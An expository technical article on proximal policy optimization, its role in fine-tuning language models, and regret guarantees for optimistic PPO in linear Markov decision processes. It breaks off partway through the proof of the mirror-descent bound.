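# Convergence guarantees for PPO in linear Markov decision processes and why they do not transfer to language models

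## Background: reinforcement learning, PPO and language-model fine-tuning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trying actions and receiving rewards. OpenAI published it in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a standard way to fine-tune large language models. A pretrained model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and PPO adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. Developers used close variants of PPO to train several open models released in 2026.

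Theorists later proved that some versions of PPO reach near-optimal behavior, but mostly in simpler, idealized decision problems, and often for versions that differ from the one engineers use. Whether such a theorem is relevant to a language model depends on what kind of decision problem text generation is and on exactly what the theorem proves.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, a set of A possible actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhong and Zhang, 2023) uses the episodic version, in which the learner goes through K episodes of H steps each, and H is called the horizon.

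A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. The value function V is the total reward a policy can expect from a given state until the end of the episode. The Q-function is the same expectation after a particular first action. The two determine each other, working backward from the last step:

$$Q_h^\pi(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V_h^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, Q_h^\pi(s,a)$$

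The advantage of an action is Q minus V, or how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. Below, Â denotes an estimate of the advantage and A denotes the number of actions.

Suppose a toy language model has a vocabulary of two tokens, "1" and "2" (A = 2), and must answer the prompt "3 × 4 =" with two tokens (H = 2). The response "12" gets a reward of 1, and the other three responses get a reward of 0. The policy starts with "1" half the time, and after a "1" it writes "2" with probability 0.8. The value is then 0.8 after an opening "1", 0 after an opening "2", and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at the start. Opening with "1" therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4, and opening with "2" has an advantage of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

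Real text generation has the same structure. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, after the last token. Adding a token to a text produces exactly one longer text, so the transitions are deterministic, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. All the randomness comes from the policy. The state contains the whole history, so the Markov condition holds automatically, but the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token responses has about 4,700 digits.

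Many reinforcement-learning problems also discount the future, multiplying a reward that lies h steps ahead by γ^h for some γ below 1. Language-model training normally does not. Lambert reports that virtually all implementations for training on human feedback set γ to 1, since the reward applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less weight. Lambert thinks discounting may return as models take longer series of real actions such as tool calls. Older theoretical bounds contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite at γ = 1, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds for text that depend on the response length H instead.

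### The two forms of PPO

PPO is a policy-gradient method. These methods treat the policy as a function of parameters θ (the network's weights in a language model) and move θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J(θ). To estimate that direction, the algorithm samples episodes, multiplies the gradient of log π(a | s) by the estimated advantage at each step, and averages the results over all steps. Actions that did better than average become more likely and the rest become less likely.

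The estimate is only correct for samples from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed, and strictly speaking the data is out of date. Sampling is expensive, so Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a way to take several steps on each batch. Doing this with the plain objective, they found, often led to destructively large changes in the policy. Their remedy starts from the importance ratio, the probability of the sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old policy that generated the data:

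$$\rho_h(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

The average of ρ times the estimated advantage is a surrogate objective. It stands in for the true expected reward, and it matches the true gradient as long as the new policy equals the old one. It becomes less reliable as the two move apart, so something has to hold them together. The KL-penalized form of PPO does this by subtracting a penalty:

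$$L^{\text{KL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\rho_h(\theta)\,\hat A_h - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β on the KL penalty can be fixed or adaptive. If it is adaptive, the algorithm halves β after an update that changes the policy much less than a target amount and doubles β after an update that changes it much more.

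The clipped form has no penalty term. It limits what the objective can gain from a large ratio:

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_h(\theta)\,\hat A_h,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_h(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_h\big)\Big]$$

Here clip replaces a ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint, and ε is typically 0.2. In the toy model, the opening token "1" had an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.4. Suppose a few updates raise its probability to 0.7. The ratio is then 1.4, the unclipped term is 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The minimum is 0.48 and stays there if the probability rises further, so this sample's gradient is zero. If the updates had instead lowered the probability to 0.3, the ratio would be 0.6 and the minimum would be the unclipped 0.24, which still has a gradient that raises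 the probability. For a negative advantage, the gradient is zero when the ratio is below 1 − ε, but not when it is above 1 + ε. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio, since updates driven by other samples can still move it outside the interval.

Schulman and colleagues preferred clipping because it scored best in their experiments. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74, the best fixed penalty 0.72, and the surrogate with neither clipping nor a penalty −0.39. These experiments used small networks (two layers of 64 units) on tasks very unlike text generation, but clipping became the usual choice in language-model training too.

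PPO descends from trust region policy optimization, which is justified by a proved lower bound on the new policy's performance. The bound is the surrogate minus a penalty for the largest KL divergence in any state, and any update that raises it must improve the policy. Both forms of PPO depart from this argument. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) points out that without the KL term, the surrogate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The theory of linear MDPs developed around the penalized form. Zhong and Zhang use a KL-penalized update, but with the two distributions inside the KL term in the opposite order from the 2017 paper.

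### A fine-tuning run

The initial policy is a pretrained language model, which has often also had some supervised training on example responses. Each round of training then follows the same steps.

1. The system draws a batch of prompts, and the current policy samples one or more responses to each.
2. A scorer gives each finished response a single number. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, or an automatic checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on a program.
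3. The system turns these scores into an advantage estimate for every token.
4. The optimizer splits the batch into minibatches and takes one or more gradient steps on the PPO objective. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the PPO run behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case. The run sampled 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, in batches of 512. It split each batch into 8 minibatches and used each minibatch for one update, with clipping parameter ε = 0.2 and no discounting, so the policy received roughly 4,000 updates. In MDP notation, the number of episodes K was 256,000 and the horizon H was at most about 1,000.

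Most runs of that generation also kept a frozen copy of the initial policy, called the reference model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes how the reward at each token includes a penalty of β times the log of the policy's probability for that token over the reference model's probability, with the score for the whole response added at the last token. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. This KL penalty differs from the one in PPO's penalized form, which measures the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch. That policy changes every round, while the reference model stays fixed for a whole run or a long stretch of it.

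Estimating the advantage is the hard part of the third step. PPO in its original form trains a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. With a critic V and no discounting, each token has a one-step error, δ = (reward at this token) + V(next state) − V(this state). Generalized advantage estimation adds up the errors from that token onward, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per step. At λ = 1, the sum is the total remaining reward minus V(this state). The critic is trained alongside the policy. In the pseudocode of *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), each minibatch step lowers a combined loss, in which one part updates the policy and another trains the critic to predict the rewards that followed.

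A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory, and a single reward at the last token gives it little to learn from at the earlier ones. For these reasons *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is PPO with a group average in place of the critic. The policy samples a group of G responses to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and every token of response i receives the same advantage:

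$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the toy model samples "12", "12", "11" and "21". The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the first two responses get +1 on both tokens and the other two get −1. The opening "1" of "11" therefore gets −1, although its true advantage is +0.4. Such errors largely average out over many samples, because four in five responses that open with "1" are correct, but any single estimate is crude. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The training of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open-source models, filters out groups that are all correct or all incorrect.

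GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping, so Qi and colleagues count it as a variant of PPO. It moves the reference penalty from the reward into the loss, and many later systems have dropped the penalty. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run without it and says that large open systems have converged on leaving it out. In the experiments in *Frontier Learning* (2026), which use small open models, the penalty coefficient is zero in all but the longest runs.

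| Run | Baseline for the advantage | Batch and updates | Longest response (tokens) | Reference KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Learned critic | 512 responses, 8 updates | about 1,000 | 0.02 |
| *DeepSeekMath*, 2024 | Average of 64 responses | Batch size 1,024, 1 update | 1,024 | 0.04 |
| *Frontier Learning*, 2026 | Average of 8 responses | 64 prompts, minibatches of 16 | 2,048 or 4,096 | 0 or 0.0001 |

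The DeepSeekMath run made only one update per batch. At the first gradient step on a batch, the new policy still equals the old one, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Lambert explains that with only one step per batch, PPO and GRPO reduce to something close to the plain policy gradient.

In current systems, however, the data can be off-policy before the first gradient step. One set of machines samples responses with fast software and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Their weights often differ too, because the sampling machines would otherwise sit idle while waiting for each update. The tokens in the Mellum2 run could be up to two training steps old. For some parts of K2-Horizon the lag was at most one policy version, and for others generation continued while new weights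 arrived. Lambert concedes that recent empirical results therefore tend to be "slightly outside of the theoretical proofs", which assume that every sample comes from the policy being trained.

### Four kinds of convergence guarantee

Papers on PPO use "convergence" for promises of very different strength. The most ambitious is sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward that the learner loses over K episodes compared with the best fixed policy:

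$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big( V_1^{\pi}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \Big)$$

where π_k is the policy in episode k and s₁ the starting state. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode goes to zero. A regret of 10√K, for instance, means an average loss of 0.1 after 10,000 episodes and 0.01 after a million. Every episode counts, including those the learner spends trying out bad actions, so a regret bound covers exploration as well as optimization. It does not say that the very last policy is good, only that a policy picked at random from the K would be close to optimal on average.

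Convergence to a global optimum means that the policy's expected reward approaches the highest achievable value. Theorems that prove this often assume exact gradients and don't address how many samples are needed to estimate them. They also tend to need strong assumptions about the policy. In its review of earlier work, *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tabular softmax policy, which, unlike any language model, has a separate parameter for every action in every state.

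For more general policies, proofs usually guarantee only a stationary point, where the gradient of J(θ) is zero. Döring and colleagues prove a result of this type for PPO, showing that the smallest gradient during training is close to zero if training is long enough and the steps are suitably small. A small gradient can be a sign of success, but it can also mean that the policy almost never receives a reward. If the toy model opens with "1" with probability 0.001 and then writes "2" with probability 0.001, it answers correctly once in a million attempts. If each choice has its own log-odds parameter, both components of the gradient are also about one millionth, so the policy is nearly stationary even though it is almost as bad as possible.

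The weakest guarantee is that each new policy is at least as good as the one before. The bounds used to prove this, including those of Qi and colleagues for text, hold for any two policies, but they subtract from the surrogate a penalty that grows with the change in the policy's token probabilities. They guarantee an improvement only when the surrogate's gain exceeds the penalty, which it usually doesn't after a large change. The improvements can also shrink toward zero while the policy is still far from the optimum, or even from a stationary point. Ranking this guarantee as the weakest is only roughly right, since an algorithm may eventually reach the optimum even if some updates make the policy worse.

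Zhong and Zhang proved that a version of PPO with exploration bonuses has sublinear regret in linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in a known d-dimensional feature map. Their bound does not depend on the number of states, so it might seem to cover language models, since text generation is an episodic MDP with far too many states to count.

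## What a linear Markov decision process assumes

A regret bound can leave out the number of states only if the learner can use observations from some states to learn about states it has never visited. In a linear MDP, the learner does this using a short list of numbers attached to each state-action pair. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (Yang and Wang, 2019) studied the model for a learner that can query a simulator from any state. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) then gave the first algorithm for linear MDPs that needs no simulator and is efficient in both data and computing time.

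### The definition

A feature map φ assigns to each state-action pair a vector of d numbers, its features. An MDP is linear in φ if, at every step h,

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_h^{(i)}(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_{h,i}$$

Each μ⁽ⁱ⁾ is a signed measure over next states, which is like a probability distribution except that its values may be negative and need not add up to 1. It does not depend on the current state or action, so these affect what happens next only through the d features.

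The learner knows φ but not μ or θ. With S states, μ contains d × S unknown numbers per step, or infinitely many if the state space is infinite. No algorithm could estimate all of them from a limited sample, but the derivation below shows that the learner doesn't need to.

The definition also bounds norms to fix the scale of the features and weights. Jin and colleagues require every feature vector to have length at most 1, and both θ and the vector of total masses of the μ⁽ⁱ⁾ to have length at most √d. The bound on total masses can hold even when the μ⁽ⁱ⁾ are large, because the positive and negative parts of a signed measure can cancel. Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, prevent this with a stricter bound, which requires the sum of V(s′)μ(s′) over next states to have length at most √d for every function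 V with values between 0 and 1.

Zhong and Zhang keep the condition on transitions but drop the one on rewards. Their learner receives the whole reward function after each episode, so it doesn't need to estimate rewards by regression. In either version, the assumption is about the environment, and the policy can depend on the state in any way.

### An example with 1,000 states

An example MDP has 1,000 states and 10 actions, so it has 10,000 state-action pairs. All pairs share the same two probability distributions over next states, μ⁽¹⁾ and μ⁽²⁾, and each pair has its own known weight w between 0 and 1. The next state comes from μ⁽¹⁾ with probability w and from μ⁽²⁾ otherwise, so the pair's features are (w, 1 − w) and the feature dimension d is 2.

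Write the transition probabilities as a table with one row per state-action pair and one column per next state. It has 10 million entries, but it is a product of two much smaller tables:

$$\underbrace{P}_{10{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = \underbrace{\Phi}_{10{,}000 \times 2}\;\underbrace{M}_{2 \times 1{,}000}$$

The learner knows the features, which are stored in Φ, so only the 2,000 entries of M are unknown. Every row of P is a mixture of the same two rows, so P has rank at most 2. The rank is the smallest number of rows whose linear combinations produce all the others. With d features, the rank is at most d, so a transition table of rank 500 needs at least 500 features. A low-rank table always has a factorization with few features, but a learner that doesn't know those features can't use it directly.

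Low rank is a strong restriction. In the example, two pairs with the same w have exactly the same distribution over next states, even if their current states have nothing else in common. The 1,000 states could not be places on a map where each action moves the learner to a neighboring place. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, proved more generally that d must be at least S/U, where U is the largest number of states directly reachable from any one state.

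This follows because every row of the transition matrix is a linear combination of at most d of its rows. Together, those d rows give positive probability to at most d × U states, so every other state has probability zero in every row. If every state is reachable from somewhere, d × U must be at least S. With 1,000 states and d = 2, some action must have at least 500 possible next states. If the 1,000 states are places on a map and a move can end in any of four neighboring places, the model needs at least 250 features. If transitions are deterministic, as they are for text, U is 1 and d must be at least the number of reachable states.

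### Why every Q-function is linear

The proofs rely on one consequence of the definition, which takes three lines to derive. Start from the equation that expresses Q through the next step's value, and substitute the linear forms:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_h^\pi(s,a) &= r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s') \\ &= \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\Big[\theta_{h,i} + \sum_{s'} \mu_h^{(i)}(s')\,V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\Big] \\ &= \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\,w_{h,i}^\pi \end{aligned}$$

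The bracket contains neither s nor a, so it is a single number for each feature, which serves as that feature's weight. The policy affects the weights but not the features, so Q is linear in the same d features for every policy. Jin and colleagues also show that the weight vector has length at most 2H√d. If the rewards aren't linear, Q minus the immediate reward is still linear in the features.

Suppose the value of the next state in the example averages 6 under μ⁽¹⁾ and 2 under μ⁽²⁾. A pair with weight w then has an expected next value of 6w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 4w. A learner that has often tried pairs with w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 will see averages near 3 and 5. It can fit a line through them and predict 4 for a pair with w = 0.5 in a state it has never visited. This requires estimating only two numbers instead of the 2,000 entries of M.

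In general the learner fits a linear function of φ(s, a) by least squares. For each past visit to a pair (s, a), the regression target is the estimated value of the state that followed. The mean of this target is exactly linear in φ(s, a), so the linear form introduces no bias. The remaining error comes from sampling noise and a small effect of regularization, and both shrink as the learner gathers data on similar features. If the mean were not linear in φ(s, a), a linear fit would stay wrong however much data the learner collected.

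The expected next value is linear in φ for any function V of the next state, not only for the value function of an actual policy. This matters because the algorithms regress on their own value estimates, which include exploration bonuses and an upper cap and so are not linear in the features. Jin and colleagues point out that their proof needs linear transitions only for value estimates of this kind. Because the estimates come from the same data as the regression, the proof has to control the error for all such functions at once.

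Small violations of the assumption are tolerable. Suppose the rewards and every row of the transition table are within ζ of a linear model, with the rows compared in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The regret bound for the algorithm of Jin and colleagues then increases by roughly ζdH²K, ignoring constants and logarithms. This term is proportional to K, so the bound on the average loss per episode does not go to zero. With d = 100, H = 100 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the bound is informative only if ζ is below about 0.0001.

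### Any finite MDP fits if d is large enough

Any finite MDP satisfies the definition if each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The corresponding μ⁽ⁱ⁾ is that pair's next-state distribution, and the corresponding entry of θ is its reward. The norm bounds also hold. But this takes d = S × A features, or 10,000 for an MDP the size of the example, and data about one pair gives no information about any other.

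Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of about H²√(d³K), again ignoring constants and logarithms. With rewards of at most 1 per step, regret can never exceed HK, so the bound is informative only once K exceeds d³H². That takes 8H² episodes for d = 2 and a trillion times H² for d = 10,000. Algorithms designed for small finite MDPs do far better in the second case, with informative bounds after about 10,000 × H episodes, but their regret grows with the number of states. The linear assumption is therefore useful only when d is much smaller than the number of state-action pairs.

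### Linear mixture MDPs

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, had already proved a regret bound for an optimistic version of PPO in a different model. They call it a "linear MDP" too, but most later papers call it a linear mixture MDP. Its features depend on the next state as well, and the unknown part is a single vector θ for each step:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_{h,i}\,\psi_i(s,a,s')$$

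The simplest case is a set of d known simulators, or base models, that the true environment combines in unknown proportions. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (2019) analyzes this case and a more flexible one in which the proportions vary with the state and action. With constant proportions, the roles of the known and unknown parts are reversed:

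| | Linear MDP | Linear mixture MDP with base models |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the learner | How much of each ingredient every state-action pair uses | The ingredients, which are complete transition models |
| Unknown | The ingredients, which are distributions over next states | The proportions, which are the same for all pairs |
| Unknown transition numbers per step (d = 2, 1,000 states) | 2,000 | 2 |
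| Highest possible rank of the transition table | d | Number of states, even if d = 1 |

Neither model is a special case of the other at a fixed dimension. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) gives an example that fits only the mixture model. The state is a number s, the action is a nonzero number a, and the i-th base model draws the next state from a bell curve centered on s + i with standard deviation |a|. Every state has its own set of curves, so no finite list of shared distributions can generate them all. Conversely, a linear MDP with infinitely many states can have shared distributions that no finite vector θ describes. Both models cover every finite MDP, but the general construction for mixtures takes S² × A features, or 10 million for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

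The transitions of text generation are known in advance, so it is trivially a linear mixture MDP with a single base model and d = 1. This is of limited help because the bound of Cai and colleagues assumes that the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode, whereas the main difficulty in fine-tuning is finding out which responses earn a reward. Mixture algorithms can also require a lot of computation, since they have to average value estimates over the next states of each base model. Zhong and Zhang give this as a reason to study linear MDPs, for which the earlier proof does not work.

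### Assuming only that Q-functions are linear

The learner ultimately needs Q-values, so the weakest natural alternative to an assumption about transitions is that the optimal policy's Q-function is linear in known features. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) proves that under this alternative, even a learner with a simulator needs a number of queries that is exponential in d or H in the worst case. Intuitively, a learner can only observe the returns of policies it follows, and the Q-functions of those policies need not be linear.

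*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed that without a simulator the problem remains exponentially hard even if the best action in every state beats the second best by a fixed margin. In the paper's construction, the learner gets useful information only by choosing the one right action or by reaching the last step, and most episodes enter a dead end long before that. The construction needs random transitions and a number of actions that grows exponentially with d. Wang and colleagues note that polynomially many samples are enough in deterministic systems.

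Another possible assumption is that the Q-functions of all policies are linear in the same features. Every linear MDP satisfies it, but the converse is false. Suppose every action in every state earns a reward of 1. Each Q-value is then the number of steps left, so a single constant feature represents every Q-function, but the transition table can have any rank. Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) showed in *Online RL in Linearly $q^{\pi}$-Realizable MDPs* that the whole difference between the two assumptions comes from states where the choice of action makes almost no difference to the Q-value. If an algorithm skips those states, what remains is approximately a linear MDP. Their algorithm learns which states to skip and needs only polynomially many samples, but they know of no efficient way to compute its steps.

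Another assumption is that applying one step of the Bellman equation, with the best next action, to any linear Q-function gives another linear Q-function. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) proved that this is strictly weaker than assuming linear transitions, although Yang and Wang describe the two as equivalent. The constant-reward example confirms that it is weaker. Jin and colleagues derive linear transitions from a stronger version, which covers the updates of every policy and requires each state to have two actions with different features. The weaker assumption is harder to use with exploration bonuses, because they make the value estimate nonlinear and the assumption covers only linear estimates. Zanette and colleagues therefore replace the bonuses with a joint optimization over all steps, and leave open whether a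 computer can solve it efficiently.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for deterministic transitions that assumes only that every policy has a linear Q-function. The algorithm stops changing the policy in states it has explored well, so the returns it recorded there remain valid for later policies. Its regret is about dH³√K, and it allows random starting states and random rewards. Text generation fits this setting because prompts are random and transitions are deterministic. However, the theorem requires a known feature map in which the Q-function of every policy is linear, including policies that training is unlikely to produce. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard if linearity holds only for a restricted class of policies.

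## Optimistic PPO in linear Markov decision processes: algorithm, proof and rates

Zhong and Zhang's algorithm, OPPO+, extends OPPO, the optimistic version of PPO that Cai and colleagues designed for linear mixture MDPs. "Optimistic" means the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict well, so that the policy tries them.

A learner that starts from a random policy needs a method like this. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *PC-PG* that ordinary policy-gradient methods can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, if only one sequence of 50 two-way choices earns a reward, a random policy finds it about once in 10¹⁵ episodes, and every gradient estimate is zero until then.

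### One round of OPPO+

OPPO+ starts with a policy that gives all actions equal probability. It divides the K episodes into batches of B episodes and changes the policy only between batches. Each batch has three steps.

1. The algorithm updates the policy, using the Q-estimates from the previous batch.
2. It estimates the Q-function of the new policy, working backward from step H to step 1.
3. It runs the new policy for B episodes and stores every transition.

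The expected next value is linear in the features φ(s, a), so at step h the algorithm fits the weights to its estimate V̂ of the next step's values. It uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

$$\hat w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_{\tau} \Big(\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top w - \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau)\Big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The sum runs over all earlier episodes τ, including those from older policies. Old data remain valid here because the transition probabilities do not depend on the policy.

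The algorithm also keeps a d × d matrix that records which features the data cover, and computes an uncertainty u from it:

$$\Lambda_h = \lambda I + \sum_\tau \phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)\,\phi(s_h^\tau,a_h^\tau)^\top, \qquad u_h(s,a) = \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top \Lambda_h^{-1}\, \phi(s,a)}$$

The exploration bonus is β times u, where β is a constant that the proof determines. If every state-action pair has its own feature and λ = 1, the bonus is β/√(n + 1) for a pair with n visits. With shared features, a visit to one pair also lowers the bonus of similar pairs. In the example with 1,000 states, the features are (w, 1 − w). If the learner has made 99 visits, all to pairs with w = 1, the bonus is 0.1β for pairs with w = 1, β for pairs with w = 0, and about 0.5β for pairs with w = 0.5.

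The Q-estimate is the reward plus a truncated prediction of the next value:

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \min\big\{\phi(s,a)^\top \hat w_h + \beta\, u_h(s,a),\; H-h\big\}^+$$

The superscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, and H − h is the most reward that can remain after step h. This truncation is unrelated to PPO's clipping. Averaging Q̂ over the policy's actions gives V̂ for step h, which the regression for step h − 1 uses.

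*Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) explains why some limit of this kind seems necessary. The regression implicitly estimates the transition probabilities, but some of its estimates can be negative, and their absolute values can add up to more than 1. Without a limit, the errors may then grow exponentially with H. In small finite MDPs the learner can estimate each transition probability by counting, so the problem does not arise.

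The reward function may change from one episode to the next, and an adversary may choose it. OPPO+ therefore uses the average reward function of the previous batch. If it used the reward function of only one episode per batch, an adversary could set the rewards to zero in exactly those episodes, and the algorithm would have only zero rewards to learn from.

### The policy update

For the update, OPPO+ maximizes a surrogate objective with a KL penalty. The policy can depend on the state in any way, so the problem splits into a separate one for each state:

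$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The step size α is the inverse of the penalty coefficient. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must be the same constant, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Hence Q̂(s, a) − (1/α) log(π/π_old) takes the same value for every action, and solving for π gives

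$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,\hat Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{old}}(a'\mid s)\,\exp\big(\alpha\,\hat Q(s,a')\big)}$$

The update multiplies each old probability by exp(αQ̂) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a state has three equally likely actions with Q-estimates 1, 0 and 0, and α = 0.5. The multipliers are e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, 1 and 1, so the new probabilities are about 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. Ten updates with the same estimates would raise the probability of the best action to about 0.99. Adding a constant to all three estimates doesn't change the new probabilities, so advantages would give the same result as Q-values.

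Starting from equal probabilities, the policy after several batches is proportional to the exponential of α times the sum of all Q-estimates so far. The proof depends on this form, which results from putting the two policies inside the KL term in the opposite order from the 2017 PPO paper. With the 2017 order, the solution would be π_old/(α(c − Q̂)) for a normalizing constant c, and the estimates would not simply add up.

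### Why the policy changes only once per batch

In OPPO, Cai and colleagues update the policy after every episode. With this schedule, the analysis fails for linear MDPs because V̂ is estimated from the same data used in the regression. Chance fluctuations in the data can therefore affect both the target function and the points where the regression evaluates it, which the usual regression error bounds do not allow for.

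Linear mixture MDPs avoid this difficulty. Their unknown vector θ is the same for every value function, so the learner can pair each old transition with the value estimate it had before observing that transition. In a linear MDP, the regression weights depend on V̂, so the learner has to recompute all the targets whenever V̂ changes.

The standard solution is to bound the error for every function V̂ could be. This bound depends on the covering number, which is the smallest number of functions such that every possible V̂ is close to one of them. A more flexible policy makes more value functions possible, so β has to be larger.

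For an algorithm that always takes the action with the highest estimate, the logarithm of the covering number is only about d², since d weights and a d × d matrix determine Q̂. A policy with arbitrary probabilities could add a term that grows with the number of actions. Zhong and Zhang avoid that term through the exponential form of the policy. After L updates, L earlier Q-estimates determine the policy completely, so the logarithm is at most about L × d². Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

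$$\beta \approx dH\sqrt{L}$$

If the policy changed in every episode, L would be K and β would be about dH√K. Even a pair that had its own feature and was visited in every episode would then have a bonus of about dH, which is more than the total reward of an episode, so the bound would be useless. With batches of B episodes, L is K/B, so longer batches allow smaller bonuses. They also mean fewer policy updates, so the proof needs a value of B that balances the two effects.

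### The proof

The proof begins by measuring how far the estimates are from satisfying the equation that links Q-values to the next step's values. The Bellman error is

$$\delta_h^k(s,a) = r_h^k(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\hat V_{h+1}^k(s')\big] - \hat Q_h^k(s,a)$$

It is negative where Q̂ is too high. Writing π* for the best fixed policy, an exact identity splits the regret into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \underbrace{\sum_{k,h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi_h^*(a\mid s_h) - \pi_h^k(a\mid s_h)\big)\hat Q_h^k(s_h,a)\Big]}_{\text{policy-optimization error}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k,h} \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\delta_h^k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\delta_h^k]\Big)}_{\text{Bellman error}}$$

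The policy-optimization error is the loss the learner would have even with correct Q-estimates, because its policy moves toward better actions only gradually. The Bellman error is the loss from incorrect Q-estimates.

**Policy optimization.** The multiplicative update is a form of mirror descent, a family of optimization methods in which the designer chooses how to measure the size of a step. Here the measure is KL divergence. For the update from batch i to batch i + 1, the formula implies that in every state

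$$\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi_i(a\mid s)\big)\hat Q_i(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha H^2}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_i) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{i+1})}{\alpha}$$

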